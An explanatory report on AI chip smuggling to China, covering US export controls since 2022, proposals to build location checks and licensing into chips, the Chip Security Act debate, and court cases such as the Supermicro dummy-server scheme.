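# AI chip smuggling and whether controls built into chips can withstand it

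## AI chips, export controls and the idea of a chip that checks itself

AI chip smuggling is the movement of processors built for artificial intelligence to countries or buyers without the required US licence. China is the main destination. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has required a licence to send the most powerful of these chips there, but some have kept arriving without one. Chinese companies also rent restricted chips over a network from data centres in other countries.

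Smuggling has prompted proposals to build part of the enforcement into the chips themselves. A chip could report where it is, prove what its owner uses it for, or stop working unless it holds a valid licence. Sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2025, want to make location checks compulsory. Specialists disagree about whether such functions would withstand an owner's attempts to disable them, and much of the disagreement stems from how the chips are made, sold and used.

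### From the designer to the data centre

An ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time, while an AI chip does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Training or running a neural network consists mostly of these operations. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia, the dominant company in the market, first sold for PC games. The letter in an Nvidia model number usually marks the generation, so the A100 belongs to Ampere, the H100 and H200 to Hopper, and the B300 to Blackwell. Supply is tight. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) attributes this to a difficult manufacturing process that only a few companies have mastered and to a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor.

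Developers train large models on many chips at once. Server makers typically mount eight chips in a single machine, with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Data centre operators stack these servers in racks and join them with fast links into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on the same job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses for training. The links matter nearly as much as the chips, because a chip is idle while it waits for results from others.

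Only a few companies supply the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with equipment from the Dutch company ASML and a few others. O'Gara and colleagues see this concentration as one reason to regulate AI through its hardware. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time, and the firms that make it are mostly in the United States and allied countries. The regulated chips are also a small share of production, as high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 2.5 of every million chips produced in 2023.

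Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into machines and sell them directly or through distributors and resellers. The buyer may be a company with its own data centre, a large cloud provider, or a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. The people running programs on the chips may be the buyer's customers in another country. A few years later, the owner may go bankrupt or upgrade, and the servers go on sale again. The chips therefore often have more than one owner, but the designer's records may cover only the first buyer.

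A customer's billing address can be a poor guide to where its goods are shipped. Burke and Benson, of the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus, quote Nvidia's annual report for fiscal year 2025 in their timeline of the controls and reported smuggling. Customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for 18% of the company's revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia said customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing. This is an ordinary commercial practice, but it means that an investigator who starts from a Singapore billing address will usually start in the wrong country.

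The chip designer still has some power to block shipments of new servers, though this doesn't affect servers already delivered. In late November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that Nvidia would block their orders, according to *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article relaying Financial Times reporting.

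### The controls since 2022, and what may go to China now

An export control requires exporters to apply for a licence, but it is not an outright ban. Officials review each application under a stated policy. They almost always refuse if the policy is a "presumption of denial", but may approve if it is "case-by-case review".

The US government first restricted Nvidia's AI chips by letter on 26 August 2022, telling the company that it now needed a licence to send the A100 and H100 to China. BIS turned this into general rules on 7 October. In its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS said the rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips with military uses.

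The 2022 rules were based on both a chip's calculating speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower links, releasing the A800 in late 2022 and the H800 by March 2023. Burke and Benson quote the company's assurance that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. Export control was therefore already using a restriction built into a chip in 2022, though the restriction was fixed and did not depend on where the chip was or who had it.

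BIS closed that loophole on 17 October 2023. It replaced the link-speed criterion with limits based on processing performance and performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area. The density test was meant to stop buyers from getting the same power from a larger number of small chips. The A800 and H800 now needed licences too. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay within the new limits.

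In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world and set national caps on chips for most countries, with exemptions for 18 allies. GAO, the audit office of Congress, records that exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. They never had to, because on 13 May BIS began to withdraw the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to an update to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That rule also requires licences for chips bound for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

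In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export the H20, and Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge for inventory and commitments. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip, and AMD's comparable MI325X to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the proceeds. (The date is from a law firm's analysis on JD Supra, a legal publishing site.) BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

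The rule sets two limits. The first is on total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. TPP must be below 21,000. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The second limit is on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, which must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's bandwidth is about 4,800. Blackwell chips such as the B300 exceed both limits.

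A chip under both limits still needs a licence, and the licence has conditions. Shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. The sale may not delay American orders. Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample to confirm that the chips are what the exporter says they are. The Chinese recipient has to screen its own customers so that barred parties do not get remote access. All of these conditions rely on certificates, procedures and sampling.

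As of early December 2026, chips too weak to fall under the controls can be exported to most Chinese buyers without a licence. The H200 and its equivalents can be exported with a licence, and anything stronger faces a presumption of denial. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes that BIS made in November, and a change to the H200 policy is not among them. The easier review for the H200 and its equivalents covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. An H200 sent to Shenzhen from a third country still faces the presumption of denial.

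Legal sales have started and stopped. In July 2026 a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was also holding back sales, and the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries only in August, after Beijing issued its own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the licensed shipments had stopped, but she gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

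A chip's legal status can change quickly. On the day of Trump's H200 announcement, the Justice Department made public a case about the smuggling of H100s and H200s to China. Axios' *DOJ: 2 men detained over scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China* reported that a Houston man and his company had already pleaded guilty, and that prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. The announcement didn't help the defendants, who had no licence, but exporters would soon be able to apply to sell the H200.

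Export rules have changed every few months, but a server works for years, so controls built into its hardware can become outdated. A list of permitted countries fixed into an H20 at the factory in 2024 would have been out of date by April 2025. A chip also has no way to detect from its own circuits whether the US government has granted its owner a licence. A useful mechanism therefore has to take outside instructions after the sale, which makes it very important who may send them.

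### Diversion, smuggling, the grey market and remote access

These terms describe different acts, though news reports often use them interchangeably. A control that works against one act may be useless against another.

Diversion is the movement of a chip from its declared buyer or location to an unauthorised one. If a reseller sells a server for use at a university in Warsaw and it ends up at a company across town, its chips have been diverted. This may be a breach of contract, but it may not break any export law.

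Smuggling is diversion that breaks export or customs law, usually through intermediaries or false paperwork. The Houston case is one example. Another would be a shipment of H100s that left the United States labeled as uncontrolled computer parts.

The grey market is trade outside the maker's authorised sales channels. It can be legal, as when a start-up in Texas closes down and sells its used H100s through a broker to another Texan firm. If a later buyer exports those chips to China without a licence, that is smuggling. Nvidia may have no record of either the resale or the export.

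Remote access means using chips over a network while they stay in another country. A developer in Hangzhou that rents time on servers in Kuala Lumpur moves no hardware. For years this was generally lawful, and small amounts of such rental remain outside the November 2026 rule. A chip that accurately reported its location would report Kuala Lumpur, without revealing anything about the developer in Hangzhou.

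### What a chip could be made to do

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that helps someone check or enforce a rule about the chip. Firmware is the low-level software, stored on the device, that starts the hardware and controls its basic operation before any of the owner's programs run. The definition is broad enough to include a cryptographic circuit etched into the silicon, a firmware update sent to chips already in use, and a seal on the server's case.

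The proposals fall into three groups. The first, location verification, reports where a chip is, so that its owner can show it has not left the declared data centre. In the second, the chip produces evidence of how it has been used, such as how much computation went into a training run or how many other chips it has connected to. The third limits what a chip can do. Under firmware licensing, which O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid signed licence. Another proposal in this group caps the number of chips that can join one cluster.

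Proposals for such chips differ in how much the hardware must do. If a chip only reports its location, people must notice a wrong or missing report and act on it. No one needs to act when a chip limits itself, but its owner has a much stronger motive to defeat it, and a mistake can shut down a lawful data centre. Some proposals combine the two. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that Washington would have less reason to extend its controls to the third countries through which smugglers work if chips could reliably prove their location and those that ended up in a forbidden country could be switched off.

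### How a chip proves which chip it is

All three families depend on digital signatures, a cryptographic technique much older than AI chips. The signer has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message, but not to produce a new signature. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails.

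A device key is a private key that the manufacturer places in a chip, or that the chip generates for itself, and that is never supposed to leave it. The manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key. Attestation is a statement that the chip signs with this key about its identity, its software or its activity. Suppose that Nvidia wants to confirm that a particular H100, sold to a data centre in Jakarta, is still in service and runs approved firmware. The exchange would go roughly like this:

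1. Nvidia's server picks a random number, long enough that it will never come up twice, and sends it to the chip as a challenge.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware, a short number that would come out differently if anyone had altered the code.
3. It puts the challenge, the fingerprint and its own identity into one message, signs the message with its device key and sends it back.
4. Nvidia's server checks the signature against the public key on record, checks that the challenge is the one it has just sent, and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions.

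Because each challenge contains a fresh random number, the owner cannot record one good reply, sell the chip and replay the recording for years. A correct reply shows that something holding the device key answered after the challenge was sent.

The signed reply does not show that the chip is in Jakarta, since the chip could have signed it in Shenzhen. Location verification therefore has a trusted computer at a known place measure how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means that whatever signed it is nearby. Proof of use adds records of the chip's work to the signed message. Firmware licensing reverses the roles, so an outside authority signs the licence and the chip checks the signature before it runs at full speed.

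Location checks and proofs of use also assume that the device key exists only inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could answer every challenge correctly from an ordinary computer, wherever the chip was.

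## Four positions on building controls into chips

The purpose of an on-chip control determines whether the risk of a stolen key rules it out. A location check can be useful to a customs investigator even if some smugglers fool it. Two governments that rely on chips to enforce an agreement between them need a control that is far harder to defeat. People who argue about on-chip controls often misunderstand each other because they have different devices in mind.

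Supporters of location checks want a cheap way to detect smuggling soon, even if it is imperfect. A smaller group of researchers wants chips that can enforce rules against their owner's wishes. Chipmakers and their trade associations oppose any law that requires such functions. Others would rather put the effort into investigators, inspections and rules for cloud companies. Some people hold two of these views.

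### The bill at the centre of the dispute

Most of the recent statements concern the Chip Security Act. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, described the plan in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), before the House bill was introduced on 15 May 2025. He wanted regulators to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting up. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga as lead sponsor, Foster as co-lead, and Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton as sponsor of the Senate version.

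*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two phases in the original bill. In the first, only location verification would become compulsory, within 180 days. In the second, the Commerce and Defense Departments would study further mechanisms, such as protection against tampering or ways to slow a chip down, and Commerce could require them within two years.

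The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. The text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and counts periodic on-site audits as one. Company attestations and location signals from the chip would also count, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Commerce accepted audits alone, an exporter could comply with chips that send no signal.

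As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law but was close to a vote. It was one of three chip bills that lawmakers wanted to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed.

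### Location checks as a tripwire

BIS usually doesn't know where a chip is once it has gone abroad. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the agency "has no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. A location check would help officials decide. Suppose a reseller in Malaysia buys 10,000 chips, and 9,600 of them respond from roughly where they should be. Officials can leave those alone and ask about the other 400. Some of the 400 will be unplugged in a storeroom, and a smuggler may have hidden a few diverted chips among the 9,600, but inspectors will still have a much shorter list to check.

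The same reasoning appears in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 brief by Asher Brass of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The think tank did much of the early work on the idea. Regulators could use location data to decide where to send investigators and to find missing chips. Brass also suggested that regulators might later lock or slow down chips remotely if they were in forbidden places.

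The speed of detection matters as well as the length of the list. Erich Grunewald, also of IAPS, described the usual smuggling pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Regular checks could alert officials when the chips leave the third country, perhaps early enough to question the company before it disappears.

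Supporters also argue that the system would be cheap. Transformer reports IAPS estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers, the trusted computers that time a chip's replies. Each server would cost about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. At those prices, even 500 servers would cost about as much each year as 250 to 350 smuggled chips. This comparison excludes the cost of staff to follow up the alerts.

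Supporters of the checks argue that they make smuggling harder, more expensive and more likely to be discovered, though none promises to catch every smuggler. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary of 26 May, concedes that perfect security may be impossible. FDD Action, an advocacy group for a strong US foreign policy, endorsed the bill on 25 March 2026, arguing that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling on the present scale unless companies have both the technology and the duty to report it.

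The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, also makes an argument that should appeal to exporters. Without a way to track chips, officials must either block sales to whole regions or accept that some chips will go on to China. Blocked customers have a reason to help build up Chinese suppliers. The group argues in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that with location checks, BIS could approve more exports and concentrate its few investigators on the suspicious ones. This argument depends on BIS relaxing its rules in return, which the bill's supporters cannot guarantee.

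Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter supporting the bill, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They know the trade, but a tracking law might also bring them customers.

### Chips that enforce rules

If a location check shows that a chip is in Shenzhen, American officials cannot retrieve it, and its new owner may have little to fear from an American court. This is one reason to want a chip that can disable itself.

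The most ambitious proposal is in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. It is mainly about agreements between governments, and smuggling is a side issue. Rival states are reluctant to restrict their own AI developers unless they can be confident that the others will do the same. Ordinary inspections could give them that confidence but would also expose military and commercial secrets. A trusted third party could inspect everything and report only whether each state had kept its word, but the major powers are unlikely to agree on who that should be. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose building a mechanism into the chip to do the third party's job.

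Petrie and colleagues call their design a flexHEG. It adds a second processor that checks what the AI chip does, inside an enclosure that erases the chip's secret keys if someone tries to open it. A government could then prove that a model's training stayed below an agreed amount of computation without revealing anything else about the model. The chip could also enforce the limit. Petrie and colleagues see enforcement as necessary where the threat of punishment fails, because terrorists may not care about punishment and powerful states can resist it.

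Such a device would give a great deal of power to whoever writes its rules. The report doesn't settle who that should be, and its options range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. All the designs would be open source so that rivals could examine them. The mechanism that erases the keys would be separate from the rest, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But the chip might have to install a firmware update about every three months or stop working. That would make its owner dependent on whoever issues the updates, even if nobody could switch the chip off directly.

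Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of these controls is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They want research to start well before any treaty needs the hardware. Controls that must withstand the chip's owner are very hard to build when that owner may be a government. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the unsolved problems.

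RAND, the American research organisation, proposed a more modest scheme in January 2024. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the idea, summarises two mechanisms from RAND's report. One is a form of offline licensing in which each licence covers a certain amount of processing. The other, a "fixed set", limits which chips can communicate with each other, so that a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into one large cluster. Neither needs an agreement between rival powers. EA Crux Project, a wiki, quotes the report as calling such mechanisms "a complement to, but not a substitute for all, export controls".

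This research community is small. Gabriel Kulp, the RAND report's lead author, and James Petrie both co-wrote the paper by O'Gara and colleagues. Petrie has also supported the simpler location checks, telling Transformer that the key they need is already inside Nvidia's processors. Using an alarm now doesn't rule out an enforcing chip later, and opponents of both worry that the alarm will lead to the enforcing chip.

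### The case against a mandate

In late July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia replied on 5 August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which David Reber Jr. pointed out that hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars contain the company's GPUs. He argued that a built-in way to disable the chips would be a single point of failure, and that hostile hackers would look for it. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

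In its statement, Nvidia gives the historical example of the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found a serious flaw in it, and hardly anyone bought it. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check would not give anyone access to the data on a chip, and says that it too opposes backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

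In its statement, Nvidia opposes hardware that disables a chip or secretly lets outsiders in, but accepts optional software features that the user controls. Supporters of location checks cite this as a concession, but it gives their case only limited support because a smuggler would switch off an optional check.

Opponents also say that the technology isn't ready. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, seems to have been more optimistic in private. According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, had nothing in writing, and got no public confirmation from Nvidia. A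 company can also think a function is feasible but that requiring it is a bad idea.

The dispute over timing is partly about what needs to change, so the conflicting estimates could both be right. Critics say 180 days is far too short, because a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years. IAPS has estimated that a location check could be ready in as little as six months, but that assumes new firmware on existing chips.

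Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argued against the bill on security grounds in 2025. American hospitals, companies and military systems would use the same chips as foreign customers, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking function might learn where sensitive machines are. Chips with an old flaw could stay in service for years. O'Grady also expects extra components, higher power consumption and slower processing. CAIS Action Fund answers that a software update could use chips' existing attestation features, and that the location data would stay at the company unless there was credible evidence of diversion.

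The two organisations quote different parts of the bill on kill switches. O'Grady cites a section of the Senate version that orders a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The CAIS Action Fund cites a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring a kill switch. That clause leaves Congress free to require one later, so it is weaker than the ban the organisation takes it to be.

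For exporters, the reaction of foreign customers may matter more than any technical flaw. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, written by Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council and published in DQIndia in March 2026, describes allies' worries about American technology as unfounded but growing. Flynn argued that a tracking law would make these worries worse and that Chinese firms would advertise their own products as free of tracking. He objected especially to the bill's mention of "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting what customers run on their chips. TechNet, another trade association, argues that the mere perception that the United States can see into a country's data centres could lead its government to demand local alternatives. Proof that the check is secure would not fully answer this objection, because its strength depends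 on whether buyers would really leave. For now, those who left would have to accept weaker chips.

### People, inspections and cloud rules first

Few writers argue for human enforcement alone. CSIS's analysis makes the fullest case for it, concluding that hardware mandates cannot replace intelligence-led enforcement. It cites critics who expect China to fool location checks because the state controls the networks that carry the signals. Even an accurate location may not help much, since a chip in Singapore could be working for an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

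CSIS recommends more staff for BIS, better analysis of supply chains, and attachés to work with local authorities in places such as Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. Cloud companies would have to check their customers, much as banks do, and monitor high-risk AI work. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres has since partly controlled rented computing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, would test whether any chip function was feasible before Congress required it. Meanwhile, companies that volunteered for verification could get easier access to American technology.

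The trade associations recommend some of the same things. Flynn wants more money and staff for BIS instead of chip tracking, and TechNet wants better intelligence and closer work with allies. Their members sell the chips and would have to pay for a mandate, so they benefit from leaving enforcement to the government. The proposal could still be right, but it would also need funding from Congress.

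Inspections need careful design too. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the House bill provides for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Supporters of location checks would add that even surprise inspectors need to know which of thousands of buildings to visit. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends location checks, with physical inspections to follow up any leads, but warns that the checks have significant shortcomings.

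Each of these approaches also requires a government that wants to enforce the controls. In 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, doubted that the US government would continue to want this. He told Transformer that location verification only makes sense if Washington cares about restricting China's access to chips, and the White House was by then giving more weight to American firms' market share. The same doubt applies to hiring more inspectors.

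### Common ground and open questions

All four groups oppose smuggling, and nearly everyone in the American debate wants the world to keep buying American chips. The first finding in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is that AI worldwide should be built on US technology, which is also the industry's main argument against the bill. Supporters and opponents agree that BIS is short of resources. IAPS, a leading advocate of location checks, has also proposed a policy on remote access to computing, according to its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*.

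Mandatory tracking of chips is disputed, but voluntary tracking is fairly uncontroversial. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Flynn accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify chip locations.

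The positions part on eight questions:

- How many chips do smugglers divert? Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, catalogue evidence of substantial quantities, while CSET considers the exact volume unknown. A small leak would justify less intrusion than a large one.
- Does a control survive resale? Someone has to keep track of where the chip should be after the second or third sale.
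- Does remote access make location irrelevant? A location check could still matter if smuggled chips offer something that rented ones do not.
- Can officials trust reports of a chip's location and use? Critics expect owners to fake them. Supporters reply that interference would often look suspicious in itself.
- Can a chip resist its owner? An alarm can tolerate some successful attacks, but a chip that enforces a treaty has to withstand a state with time, money and physical possession.
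- What does the history of digital rights management (DRM) imply? Film studios and console makers have long used such technical limits to restrict what people do with things they own. Their record is a useful guide only if AI chips and their buyers are similar enough.
- What side effects would follow? Opponents predict new security flaws and lost sales. Supporters predict more exports, because officials would have less reason to block whole regions.
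- Who acts on an alert? A silent chip may be in China, or it may be a spare that its owner has not plugged in. Someone has to find out which, and have the authority to do something about it.

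## How many chips are smuggled, and what the court cases show

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled to China. The most detailed evidence comes from prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan, who have described hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of illegal shipments since 2025. Researchers estimate that the whole trade is worth billions of dollars a year.

Many of the claims in the court cases are still unproven allegations. A US indictment is an accusation that a grand jury has approved, and a criminal complaint is one that an investigator has sworn before a judge. A guilty plea is stronger evidence, but it settles the case only against the person who makes it, so other members of an alleged conspiracy can still contest the charges at trial.

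### Small firms and false buyers

In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese citizens, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China through a company in California. The alleged exports ran from October 2022, the month BIS published its first general rules, to July 2025, according to *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

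Three months later, agents arrested four people in Florida, Alabama and California, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Brian Raymond, allegedly owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips. The nominal buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never completed a property deal.

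The group allegedly planned four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China through Malaysia or Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, according to *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reported that the defendants received more than $3.8 million from China. At eight chips to a server, 400 A100s would fill 50 servers. A university or start-up could do a lot with them, but leading developers train on far larger clusters.

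The Houston case of December 2025 was much larger. Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. More than $50 million in payments came from China.

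Covering Katy, a local news outlet, traced one of the shipments. Hsu travelled to North Carolina in November 2024 to inspect the chips, then sent paperwork that described them only as computer servers. The chips went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. In February 2025 Commerce Department agents stopped a separate shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison.

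The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against two other men. Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, Sandkyan. Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company. Prosecutors allege that Yuan agreed to tell inspectors not to mention China, and later discussed what story might persuade the authorities to release detained equipment. Hsu admitted the facts in his case, but these are only charges. Officials seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash during the operation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

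On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in Southern California. He faces charges of smuggling, conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors valued the servers he is accused of smuggling at more than $300 million, and an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

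The alleged smuggling took place in 2023 and 2024, through Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysia-based shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024, and in one deal Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). The paperwork appeared valid when the servers left the United States because exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence at the time, according to prosecutors cited in *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026). To detect the alleged offence, someone had to find out where the servers went next.

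### The Supermicro case and the dummy servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office. Prosecutors describe the third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, as a broker and "fixer".

The alleged scheme depended on a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed its executives to order servers as though for the company's own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to Company-1 through Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty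 in scheme to divert AI servers*, reported that the controlled chips were H100s, H200s and B200s, the last from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Company-1 paid Supermicro $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often describe this as a $2.5 billion smuggling case, but that figure includes servers that may not have been diverted. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They allege diversion at other times too, without giving a total. If the allegations are true, the total could be several times $510 million.

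Company-1's orders grew until Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang then worked to lift the holds. Prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and that the group helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

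The real servers were already in China, but the auditors still expected to see them at the storage sites. The defendants allegedly filled the sites with thousands of dummies, which were non-working copies of Supermicro's machines. In an August 2025 audit, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. KEYT, citing the indictment, reported that one auditor was away from the site at entertainment Company-1 had paid for, and that Sun sent photographs and videos of the dummies instead.

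In December 2025 the Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Prosecutors also allege that Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. They describe this episode only as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the inspectors were fooled. The August audit is better evidence that a physical inspection can fail.

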